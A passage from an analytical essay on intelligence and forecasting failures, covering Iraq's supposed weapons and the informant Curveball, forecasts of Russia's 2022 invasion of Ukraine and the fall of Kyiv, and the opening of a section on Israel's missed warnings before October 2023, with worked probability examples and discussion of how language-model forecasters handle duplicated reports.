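Britain made much the same errors. The Butler Review, an official British inquiry in 2004, found that intelligence staff used "likely" and "probable" interchangeably, while their readers assumed the words expressed different degrees of certainty. Jervis also agrees with the review that the agencies took oddly little interest in the UN inspections that resumed in late 2002 and found no banned weapons.

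### Curveball

Almost all the information about the mobile biological facilities came from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence restricted American access to him. American analysts read a US defence agency's summaries of German summaries, and the one American who met him doubted him. The CIA's specialists in handling informants began checking his credibility only in late 2002, according to Jervis. Their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

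Analysts trusted Curveball partly because his story matched what they already believed. Some of the CIA officers responsible for passing on informants' reports left it to the analysts to validate him by checking whether his information fitted the other evidence. The analysts were therefore treating his reports as support for the same beliefs that had helped persuade them to trust him. Jervis raises the possibility that the story fitted so well because Curveball had researched it on the internet. If so, the analysts mistook public information about Iraq's old programmes for secret intelligence that confirmed their beliefs.

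Curveball's reports also led analysts of Iraq's chemical programme to raise their estimates and become more confident in them. Jervis thinks this kind of inference can be legitimate, since a government that makes one banned weapon is more likely to be making others, but the agencies did not explain how much their estimates depended on it.

Analysts also thought they had more sources than they did. The CIA removed identifying details before passing reports on, and its description of a single informant could change from one report to the next. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily briefing, where repeated reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

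### The arithmetic of shared sources

The effect of miscounting sources can be calculated with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.7 that Iraq has biological weapons, based on its past behaviour. The odds are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not:

0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33

Five reports then arrive. Each is twice as likely to appear if the weapons exist as if they don't, so each one doubles the odds, provided the reports are independent:

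2.33 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 74.7

74.7 ÷ (74.7 + 1) = 0.99

If all five reports repeat what one informant said, they double the odds only once:

2.33 × 2 = 4.67

4.67 ÷ (4.67 + 1) = 0.82

An analyst who put the probability that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at about 0.99 left about 1 chance in 76 of being wrong, while an analyst at about 0.82 left more than 1 chance in 6. Since Iraq had no such weapons, their Brier scores (lower is better) would be 0.97 and 0.68.

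Many reports are neither independent nor copies. Two informants may know different things but have heard the same rumour. A standard formula, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite from earlier work, gives the number of independent reports that a set of related ones is worth:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it applies only roughly to yes-or-no questions. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports count as about 1.7 independent ones and raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.88. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 reduces them to the equivalent of about 2.8, which raises the probability to 0.94.

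An analyst who counted the sources correctly would still have believed that Iraq had the weapons. An invented story is no more likely to appear if the weapons exist than if they don't, so throwing out Curveball's reports only takes the probability back to 0.7. Getting below 0.5 requires evidence against the weapons, such as inspections that find nothing. Inspectors will find nothing if Iraq has no weapons. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they also find nothing if it does. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 0.4 and lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.48. An analyst who thinks Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would miss the weapons 90% of the time would lower it only to 0.68. An analyst who had already reached 0.99 by counting one informant five times would still be at 0.97, even with the 40% figure.

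### Was the conclusion reasonable?

Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial. Analysts accepted the conclusion mainly because the whole picture was plausible. Saddam had wanted weapons of mass destruction, had the money and technicians to make them, and had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors.

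According to the postwar investigations that Jervis draws on, Saddam wanted sanctions lifted while letting Iran and his opponents at home believe that he might still have weapons of mass destruction. His scientists did not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Jervis notes that nobody proposed anything close to this before the war, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the invasion also believed that Iraq had active programmes.

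The WMD Commission agrees that the agencies could not have been expected to discover what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew, but says they could have come much closer to the truth and should have told policy makers how thin the evidence was. This differs from Jervis's view mostly in tone, since both think the agencies should have expressed more doubt.

After re-examining every sentence of the estimate, an official quoted by ProCon still believed that the agencies had been "on solid ground". This is hard to reconcile with the changes since their previous assessment in December 2000. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, write that much of the chemical and biological evidence was similar but the caveats were gone, and that the upper estimate of the chemical stockpile had grown from 100 metric tons to 500. Jervis attributes much of the change to new reports,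 but several of the most influential ones came from Curveball.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments. Cirincione (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that the commission's own report described two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability. Jervis heard hints of such transfers in confidential interviews, but no one he spoke to attributed their own errors to pressure. He also points out that the agencies refused, despite heavy pressure, to endorse the administration's claims of a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. This is good evidence that analysts could resist pressure when they disagreed with the administration, but it does not show how pressure affected them when they already agreed.

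Jervis's defence works better for October 2002 than for March 2003. Between those dates, inspectors found nothing at a supposedly important biological weapons site and saw the aluminium tubes being used in rockets, but the agencies did not reassess their conclusions. Jervis considers this perhaps the best evidence of politicisation, and suspects that people stopped looking hard at the evidence once they saw that war was coming. When an agent questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, a superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

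### What the public could read

An AI forecaster working in 2002 would have relied mostly on public text, which was more one-sided than the secret estimate. The secret estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped "We judge that" and so presented the judgment as fact. The State Department's written dissent stayed secret until the White House released it in July 2003, after the invasion. The press also carried the majority view. According to the chronology at Leading to War, the *New York Times* reported on 8 September 2002, citing anonymous officials, that Iraq had sought thousands of tubes for centrifuges.

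Doubts became easier to find in early 2003. On 24 January the Washington Post (2003) reported that specialists at the Energy Department and State Department officials disagreed with the CIA about the tubes. On 14 February Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that his teams had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He added that Iraq had not accounted for many banned weapons, but that this did not show whether they still existed. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign that the tubes were for centrifuges and said that documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector recalls watching officials repeat stories that the inspectors had specifically debunked.

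| Judgment | Grounds for doubt in public text by March 2003 | Grounds for doubt that stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear revival | The dispute over the tubes; ElBaradei's findings | The State Department's full argument |
| Biological weapons | Inspectors had found none | The case for mobile laboratories rested on one informant, whom some CIA officers distrusted |
| Chemical weapons | Inspectors had found only empty munitions | The agencies had little specific information about the stockpile |

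A careful reader could therefore have rejected the main evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons program before the war began. That reader could also have become less sure that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but had no way to learn that Powell's most vivid claim came from a source the CIA had begun to doubt.

### What a language model might have concluded

No one appears to have published a test of a language model's own judgment on this case. A current model cannot be tested on it fairly because its training data includes the outcome. For example, GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia entry *Curveball (informant)*, written from memory, called the informant's allegations discredited. The closest experiment, in *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025), had GPT-4o rate how far countries' 2002 speeches to the UN General Assembly supported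 a war to stop the spread of these weapons. The ratings measure what governments said and don't show whether the model would have believed them. Any account of what an AI forecaster would have concluded in 2002 is therefore inference.

Experiments suggest that some AI models treat copies of a report as additional evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no knowledge to check them against. With one news report, Meta's small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims. With three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 71%. Acceptance by Microsoft's phi4 rose from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model.

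The strongest of the four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 64% of the claims when given one report and 76% when given three copies of it, a rise too small to be statistically significant. When told that the copies had one source, it accepted none. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% when told that they were rewrites of a single story. This matters for Iraq because newspapers described the same official claims in their own words and usually did not know where the claims had come from.

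Newer models can do better when they have enough information. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 artificial problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and six reports from two sources. They told the models how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source were related, so each problem had one correct probability. They then compared the models' ordinary answers with the answers they gave when told to count each source only once.

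When reports from the same source erred independently, the instruction raised the average squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. The rule itself produces almost exactly that error on those problems, so the two models' ordinary answers must have been nearly perfect. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate on those problems, but it reduced Haiku's squared error by 0.030 when the reports were pure copies, presumably because Haiku had been treating some copies as new evidence. No simple rule about counting sources is right in both situations, and a forecaster in 2002 would not have known which one applied.

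Image analysis would probably not have exposed Curveball either. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* suggests that modern software could have assessed the supposed mobile laboratory in Powell's speech more accurately. But the pictures Powell showed were drawings based on informants' descriptions. The agencies did have overhead photographs that appeared to contradict one of Curveball's main claims, but according to Jervis they dismissed these as Iraqi deception.

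A model limited to public text would most likely have shared the belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq's history supported that belief, almost every government agreed, and the public version of the intelligence estimate left out much of the doubt. The model could still have been less certain than the agencies, since it would have had no career or policy to protect, but that would have depended as much on its training as on the evidence. It would have had a better chance on the nuclear question, because a model searching the news in March 2003 could have found both the dissent and the inspectors' findings.

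Researchers could test part of this with a time-locked model. One of the small financial models with cutoffs going back to 2000 might work, if any has a 2002 cutoff. Researchers could ask it for the probability that a search of Iraq would find each type of weapon, then give it Powell's speech and the inspectors' reports in turn and record how much each changed its answer. Giving the model twenty newspaper accounts of the speech instead of one would show whether it treated repetition as additional evidence.

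## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

American intelligence agencies, which had been wrong about Iraq almost twenty years earlier, and British intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many independent experts did not expect one. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and had backed separatists in the Donbas, in the east of the country, since then. In late 2021 it massed troops near the border, and on 24 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered the invasion. Many officials and analysts then expected Kyiv, the capital, to fall within days. Ukrainian forces held it, and by early April the Russians had withdrawn from the region around it.

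Some analysts underestimated Russia's willingness to invade, and some overestimated its ability to win quickly. Both errors came partly from assuming that the Russian state was competent, which implied that its government would not start such a damaging war and that its army would win one quickly.

### Why many analysts expected no invasion

*Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed forecasts, mostly in English, that scholars and think-tank analysts published between late 2021 and the invasion. Most of the forecasters thought a full invasion improbable, and a great many argued that Russia would lose far more than it could gain. Driedger and Polianskii call this utility-based reasoning, which assumes that a leader weighs the expected gains and losses of each option and picks the one with the best balance. They had also expected no invasion,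 largely for the same reason.

The forecasters described in detail how an invasion could harm Russia. Russian troops would have to occupy and govern large areas of a hostile country. Western governments could cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to arrange international payments, and stop buying Russian energy. Casualties and isolation would weaken Putin's support at home. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, assessed the risks in 2021 and forecast that Putin was "very unlikely" to invade. Even the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research thought a war would be counterproductive and turn Ukraine into another Afghanistan.

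The forecasters were right that an invasion would do Russia enormous harm, and its leaders had plenty of information to suggest that it would. According to Driedger and Polianskii, the forecasters missed how willing the regime had become to take risks. Driedger found separately that this willingness had grown with each military operation since the mid-2000s. Many forecasters also failed to consider that Putin might underestimate the harm. Officials who have since defected say that subordinates told the Kremlin what it wanted to hear. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, which froze them as soon as the war began, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that no one could have predicted such sanctions.

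Russia's leaders had some reason to expect mild sanctions. The sanctions that followed the seizure of Crimea had cost Russia an estimated 2.5 to 3% of its economic output each year, but they had largely spared oil and gas. In early 2022 German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, if Russia invaded.

Driedger and Polianskii argue that forecasters erred by relying on the evidence that was easiest to find. Good research had shown that Russian elites wanted to protect their profits, that the regime cared most about its own survival, and that it had often preferred cheap, deniable operations to open war. These findings suggested that Russia would be cautious. Evidence that Putin might gamble or miscalculate was scarce and ambiguous. A language model using the same literature would have been trained on far more text about what Russia stood to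 lose from a war than about Putin's willingness to take risks.

Some forecasters were more careful. The economist Sergei Guriev based his argument on the costs of invading but noted that Putin might see benefits that outsiders did not. Henry Hale, a specialist in Russian public opinion, made his argument conditional on Putin understanding the likely backlash. Driedger and Polianskii conclude that forecasters who hedged and considered several causes did better. This fits Tetlock's finding about foxes and hedgehogs, but the evidence is thin. Driedger and Polianskii picked prominent forecasts, few of which included probabilities that could be scored. Hedging also looks wise after any unlikely event, and the confident forecasters would have scored better than the hedgers if Russia had not invaded.

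### The leader's estimate and the analyst's

An analyst can be right that a war would cost more than it gained and still be wrong about whether it will happen, because the decision depends on the leader's estimate of the costs. Suppose that a leader who sees the costs clearly would invade 5% of the time, and a leader who underestimates them or doesn't mind them would invade 80% of the time. An analyst who is certain that Putin sees the costs clearly gives the invasion 5%. An analyst who allows a 30% chance that he doesn't gets:

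0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.275

With these invented numbers, an analyst could have raised the probability more than fivefold without changing their view of what the war would cost.

In January 2022, a colleague asked Robert de Neufville whether Russia would invade Ukraine. De Neufville is a superforecaster who works with Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. He answered, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He later told 80,000 Hours (2022) that his mistake was mirror imaging, the assumption that other people see things the way you do. He partly defended the assumption, since forecasting would be nearly impossible if people might do anything at any time.

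De Neufville changed his mind because Russia was moving blood supplies to the border and changing its rules for conscripts. He reasoned that a government might also do these things as a bluff, but thought it would be a very convincing one.

Clay Graubard, another forecaster in the same interview, had put the chance of an invasion at 62% by about 1 January. He lowered it later that month while American and Russian diplomats were talking. Near the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question.

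### The expectation of a quick victory

*The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the best-known study of the military misjudgment. Cohen and O'Brien, both historians, collected 181 reports, articles and broadcasts from February 2015 to April 2022, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets. They also held three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials.

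Before the invasion, analysts widely agreed that Russia would win quickly. In November 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies published an assessment that Russian troops would probably overrun Kyiv within hours. In December one analyst told the *New York Times* that Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east in the first 30 to 40 minutes. In January 2022 *The Economist* wrote that Russian forces might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003.

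The American government held much the same view. About two weeks before the invasion, its most senior military officer reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King reminded Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that senators had been told Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier answered that the intelligence agencies had done a great job, and pointed to their warnings that Russia would attack.

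Cohen and O'Brien argue that analysts applied different standards to Russia and Ukraine. They often mentioned corruption in Ukraine but rarely in the Russian army. They praised Russian pilots for their experience in Syria but gave little weight to the eight years that Ukrainian soldiers had spent fighting in the Donbas. Think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's perspective, all of them shortly before the invasion. Analysts also paid little attention to Ukraine's artillery, which by 2019 had become the second-largest in Europe after Russia's.

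A simple count of soldiers should have raised doubts about the expert consensus. One of the most detailed estimates before the war put 150,000 to 175,000 Russian troops near the border in late January, with at most 100,000 of them in the attacking force. Ukraine's army alone had about 150,000 soldiers. Analysts praised Russia's plan to attack from many directions because it would stretch the defenders, but many of them called it a mistake after it failed.

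Cohen and O'Brien blame the structure of the field, which 10 to 20 analysts dominated. Most had degrees in political science and careers in think tanks, they cited one another, and almost none specialised in Ukraine. Much of their funding came from the US Department of Defense, which gave them little reason to play down Russian strength. This is herding, and it meant that repetition added little information. Under the formula for related reports in the Iraq case, if the errors in the 181 sources had a correlation of 0.5, the whole collection would carry about as much information as two independent sources. At 0.2, it would carry about as much as five.

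### How much of a consensus there was

Bettina Renz, a specialist on the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, had rejected much of this argument a year earlier, in a reply to articles Cohen and O'Brien wrote soon after the invasion. Renz (2023) argues in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* that a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among specialists. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. In early 2022 the American analyst Michael Kofman wrote that it was difficult to predict how an operation would end after the opening move. Renz finds no specialist who confidently predicted victory within days or weeks.

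She blames policy makers and pundits instead. They had ignored the Russian military until it took Crimea in 2014, and then overcorrected. Fear of Russia also helped those who wanted higher defence spending, so the specialists' cautions had little effect.

Cohen and O'Brien quote a prewar paper that reported that most assessments expected Russia to surround Kyiv within days of an all-out assault. That report is hard to reconcile with Renz's account because it was written before anyone knew the result. But Renz counts researchers with Russian language skills and a record of work on the subject, while Cohen and O'Brien include newspaper articles, in which reporters shorten experts' answers and often drop the qualifications. Cohen and O'Brien also rely mainly on quotations rather than counting how many sources predicted a quick Russian win, and their collection extends two months past the start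 of the war.

Specialists seem to have been more careful in their own papers than in the press, where most people learned of their views. Officials and the press made a consensus error, but it is less certain that the specialists did. The difference matters little for a language model, because news stories that repeat a confident claim outnumber the papers that qualify it.

Christopher Dougherty, a former Pentagon adviser, offers a different defence of the analysts in *Strange Debacle* (2022). He argues that they expected Russia to follow its own doctrine, and it didn't. Its main fighting unit was supposed to be the battalion tactical group, about 800 troops with their own tanks, artillery and air defence. Instead, commanders sent small units forward without support, into ambushes. The invasion also lacked a single overall commander. He writes that no credible analyst would have predicted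 this.

Cohen and O'Brien reject the similar excuse that Putin and his security service spoiled a sound military plan. They argue that poor supply and badly protected armoured columns would have caused trouble under any plan, and that there is no evidence the generals objected to the one they had. Dougherty concedes that analysts knew about the weaknesses in supply and command and may not have given them enough weight.

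Dougherty also explains that defence analysts deliberately assume competent enemies. Overestimating an enemy wastes money, while underestimating one can lead to catastrophe. This justifies preparing for a strong Russia, but not raising the estimated probability that Russia will win. Britain's Ten Year Rule caused the same confusion between planning and forecasting, in the opposite direction. If analysts build worst-case planning into their published judgments, a model trained on those judgments will treat their caution as evidence about the likely outcome.

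Peter Rutland, a professor at Wesleyan University, notes in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) that Cohen and O'Brien are military historians, not Russia specialists, and that their critics say they want to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. He adds that Russia still held 18% of Ukraine in October 2024, so historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended then. This is a fair point about the whole war, but the forecasts in dispute were about its first days and weeks.

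Some analysts have defended themselves by saying that they were almost right. Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, on the first day, and Ukrainian guardsmen held them off long enough to prevent a quick advance into the city. Cohen and O'Brien dismiss this defence because luck could have favoured Ukraine as easily as Russia. They are too quick to conclude from a single outcome that the analysts were "simply wrong". But luck doesn't excuse analysts who never mentioned it before the war, because if a day's fighting at one airport could decide the result, nobody should have been sure of it.

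### How the forecasting crowds scored

Several platforms published forecasts before and during the invasion. Metaculus users forecast without betting money, the newly launched Manifold ran a market with play money, and Insight Prediction ran one with real money. The blog Astral Codex Ten recorded many of these forecasts at the time. The table adds Brier scores (lower is better). All dates are in 2022.

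| Date | Platform | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Metaculus | Russia invades Ukraine | 44% | Yes | 0.31 |
| 14 February | Manifold | Russia invades Ukraine | 36% | Yes | 0.41 |
| About 18 February | Metaculus | Russia invades new Ukrainian territory in 2022 | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Eve of the invasion | Insight Prediction | Russia invades Ukraine | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
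| 24 February (peak) | Metaculus | Kyiv falls by 1 April | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 28 February | Metaculus | Kyiv falls by 1 April | 69% | No | 0.48 |
| 28 February | Manifold | Russia controls Kyiv on 2 April | 54% | No | 0.29 |
| 14 March | Metaculus | Kyiv falls by 1 April | 14% | No | 0.02 |
| 21 March | Metaculus | Kyiv falls by 1 April | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The crowds beat the published experts on the invasion, but not by predicting it early. At the end of January, with Russian troops already in place, Metaculus still scored slightly worse than the 0.25 a coin toss would get. The questions had different deadlines, so the rows for different platforms are only roughly comparable.

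*900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* reports both the Metaculus figure of 65%, which gives extra weight to people with better records, and a simple median of 79%. The weighting made the forecast worse in this case (a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.04), perhaps because experienced forecasters had learned that alarming events usually don't happen. One case is weak evidence about whether weighting helps in general.

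The same article lists the public evidence the forecasters were looking at. Long-range artillery had moved into attack positions. Russia had told diplomats to leave its embassy in Kyiv, and at least 34 countries had asked their citizens to leave Ukraine. Satellite images showed a new bridge over the Pripyat river in Belarus, near the Ukrainian border. Some evidence pointed against an invasion. Russia said it was withdrawing some troops, and China's embassy in Kyiv was still working as usual.

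Insight Prediction's founder, Douglas Campbell, apologized for the platform's 78% probability of an invasion, which he considered too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reproduces part of his apology. A single wealthy user had bought most of the "No" shares, perhaps all of them by the end, which was enough to hold the price down in a new market with few traders. Campbell admitted that he could have corrected the price himself but did not.

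The crowd was about as wrong as the officials about the fall of Kyiv, and traders with money at stake did no better. The chance on the prediction market Polymarket that Volodymyr Zelensky would still be Ukraine's president on 22 April fell as low as 12% early in the invasion. He was still president on that date, so the 12% forecast has a Brier score of 0.77.

The forecasts for Kyiv then fell almost every day for weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) asks whether this was suspicious, because a good forecast should not move in a predictable direction. If forecasters expect tomorrow's figure to be lower, they should lower today's. One possible cause is that Metaculus keeps counting old predictions for a while, so its average lags behind opinion, but Polymarket doesn't do this and showed the same pattern. Forecasters may also have been slow to change their minds.

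A reader of the blog offered a third explanation, that the probability of an event happening by a deadline falls each day it doesn't happen, even if nobody learns anything else. A 69% chance on 28 February, spread evenly over the 32 days to 1 April, means a daily risk of about 3.6%. If that risk had stayed the same, the forecast would have been 48% on 14 March and 33% on 21 March, but the actual figures were 14% and 2%. Time alone therefore accounts for about 21 of the 55 points the forecast lost by 14 March, and the rest came from forecasters learning that Russia's army was weaker than they had thought.

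Metaculus forecasters lowered their estimate that Russia would take Kyiv, but barely changed their forecast on whether it would take at least three of six big cities (Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kherson) by 1 June. That probability was 71% on 28 February and still 70% on 14 March, when the forecast for Kyiv had dropped to 14%. With Lviv out of reach in the far west, Russia would have needed three of the other four cities if it failed to take Kyiv. It took only Kherson and Mariupol, so the 70% forecast had a Brier score of 0.49.

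Forecasts could also depend more on a question's wording than on the military situation. On 21 March, Metaculus forecasters gave Kyiv a 2% chance of falling but gave Russian troops a 92% chance of entering the city. Insight Prediction's market on almost the same question about troops entering Kyiv was priced at 52%. A few soldiers in an outer district might count as entering Kyiv but not as capturing it. Reports of the crowd's forecast for Kyiv therefore need to specify the question.

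### Choosing a comparison group

Russia's earlier behaviour gives a reasonable starting point for forecasting the invasion, and one that doesn't depend on expert opinion. Between 2000, when Putin became president, and the end of 2021, Russia began two new attacks on neighbouring states, on Georgia in 2008 and on Ukraine in 2014. That is 2 in 22 years, or about 9% a year. Neither attack aimed to take over the whole country, so a forecaster who looked only at these two cases would have expected a limited war, as many analysts did.

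For the troop build-up to raise a forecast from 9% to the 44% on Metaculus at the end of January, a forecaster had to believe that such a build-up was about 8 times as likely if Russia was going to invade as if it was not. Reaching 65% required a factor of about 19. Forecasters had good reason to hesitate, because Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them. The blood supplies and the embassy evacuation were stronger evidence because they were rarer and harder to explain as a bluff.

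For the fall of Kyiv, history supports almost any answer, depending on which cases the forecaster picks.

| Comparison group | What happened | What it suggests about Kyiv falling by 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals that Soviet or American troops attacked: Budapest 1956, Prague 1968, Kabul 1979, St George's (Grenada) 1983, Panama City 1989, Baghdad 2003 | All six fell within a month | Almost certain |
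| Cities whose defenders fought street by street, such as Sarajevo and Grozny | Sarajevo never fell in nearly four years of siege; Russia's assaults on Grozny took about two months in 1994–95 and six weeks in 1999–2000 | Very unlikely |
| Russia's attacks on neighbours in 2008 and 2014 | Russia took territory but no capital | Unlikely |
| Countries that started wars since 1945 | They lost 80% of those wars, according to the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow | Not much, since a country can take a capital and still lose the war |

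The 80% figure reported by The National Interest illustrates the last problem. The United States took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. A forecaster who applied the 80% to Kyiv would have reached a good answer through faulty reasoning.

The choice between the first two groups depends on whether the defenders would fight and could organise a defence. In three of the six captured capitals (Budapest, Kabul and Panama City), the attackers already had troops in or near the city. Cohen and O'Brien call Baghdad a poor comparison because Iraq's army was weak in 2003 after years of sanctions and the United States controlled the air. Analysts chose it partly because they had watched that war and knew it well.

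Dougherty adds that American analysts mostly studied a Russian attack on the Baltic states, which are small and close to Russia, so they judged how fast Russia could move from a poor comparison. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, expected something like the fall of Kabul in August 2021, when the Afghan government collapsed as the Taliban approached. He wrote afterwards that he should have taken a clue from the fact that Ukraine had defended itself adequately in the Donbas since 2014, while the Afghan government had been losing ground even with American help.

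### What a model could have concluded in February 2022

Without a search tool, a language model would probably have given the invasion a low probability. Its training data would have included the research on Russian caution and many arguments that war would do Russia more harm than good, and an invasion would have looked like a break with the past. With search, it could have found the American warnings, satellite images and embassy closures by mid-February, and a forecast near the crowd's 65% to 79% seems most likely.

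An AI forecaster could also have found good writers who urged readers to distrust the warnings. The military strategist Edward Luttwak called the intelligence community "hysterical". Hanania, who gave the invasion 65% on 2 February and 95% just before it began, reported that friends ignored the evidence and asked whether the person presenting it had been right before. Iraq had made many people suspicious of American intelligence. A model that had learned from 2002 to disbelieve such claims would have misapplied the lesson in 2022, because governments were publishing evidence that outsiders could check against commercial satellite images.

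A model would most likely have made the same error about Kyiv, because officials, newspapers and the crowd agreed, and the text about Ukraine's army was scarce and pessimistic. Some contrary evidence was public, including the troop numbers, a short War on the Rocks article about Russia's weak supply system, and a front line in the Donbas that had barely moved since 2015. Retired officers who had trained Ukrainian soldiers were also among the most optimistic commentators. But some of the best evidence was not public. In his introduction to the CSIS report, the historian Hew Strachan writes that Britain filed the reports of its own trainers in Ukraine separately and never shared them at a higher level.

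No simple rule about whom to trust would have worked on both questions. Trusting American intelligence gave the right answer on whether Russia would invade and the wrong one on whether Kyiv would fall. Luttwak argued repeatedly that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer and was therefore sure that Putin would not try. Hanania and the Russian nationalist blogger Anatoly Karlin predicted the invasion but expected little resistance. These errors fit together because someone who expects an easy war finds it easier to believe that a leader will start it. To get both questions right, a forecaster had to believe that Ukraine would fight well and that Putin did not know it, and few people believed both.

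Researchers could test part of this without leakage by using the DatedGPT model trained on text up to 2021, which covers the earlier crises but not the war. Its answers on the invasion and on Kyiv would show how far prewar text led towards the common view. But the model is small, and might be too weak for researchers to infer much about larger models from its mistakes.

The clearest advantage an AI forecaster could have had is faster revision. De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that crowd forecasts are sometimes slow because the forecasters have jobs and children. A program can read the news and update its forecast every hour, but its revisions may not be good. The Iran war of 2026 provides better evidence on how well AI models revise.

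On the Kyiv question, the crowd's Brier score averaged 0.21 over the 25 days from 24 February to 21 March, assuming that its forecast moved steadily between the dates in the table. A forecaster who started at the same 90% but reached 14% a week earlier, on 7 March, would have averaged 0.16. One who started at 50% and reached 14% on 14 March, when the crowd did, would have averaged 0.08. Starting with less confidence would have improved the score more than twice as much as revising a week faster, because most of the crowd's penalty came in the first two weeks.

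## The Hamas attack on Israel, October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, sent thousands of attackers across the border into Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The senior Israeli officers responsible for Gaza had thought a large surprise attack unrealistic. Most of the evidence before the attack was secret, whereas governments had published much of their evidence before Russia invaded Ukraine, and outsiders could check it.

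### What Israeli officials believed

*Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, in The Times of Israel, gives the fullest account of the Israeli military's later investigation of its own assumptions. Officers believed that the 2021 war in Gaza had deterred Hamas and that it did not want another large war. They saw rockets as the main threat. They thought Israel had wrecked much of the tunnel network and that a new border fence would stop a ground attack. Planners expected Hamas to cross at eight points at most, but it had more than 60 attack routes, according to Sasipornkarn (2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*).

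Officers also assumed that intelligence would warn them before any attack, so they treated quiet as a sign of safety. Hamas had organised riots along the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was calm. A duty intelligence officer told investigators there had been nothing to write in the daily report.

Israel had made a similar mistake in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, finds groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much faith in technology in both cases. Michael Milshtein, who once headed the military intelligence department for the Palestinian territories, told reporters after the attack that he had known about Hamas's drones and training videos, but that the coordination had surprised him.

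The belief that Hamas was deterred meets the definition of a consensus error. Nobody seems to have given it a probability, but the military's investigators found no meaningful attempt to question it over the years. The people who did question it were mostly junior.

### The warnings

Israel obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan, which the military called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the military's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022.

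*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes how the Israeli military dismissed warnings from those who took the plan seriously. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas had practised the invasion and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Women serving as border lookouts also reported preparations for a large attack, but their superiors ignored them.

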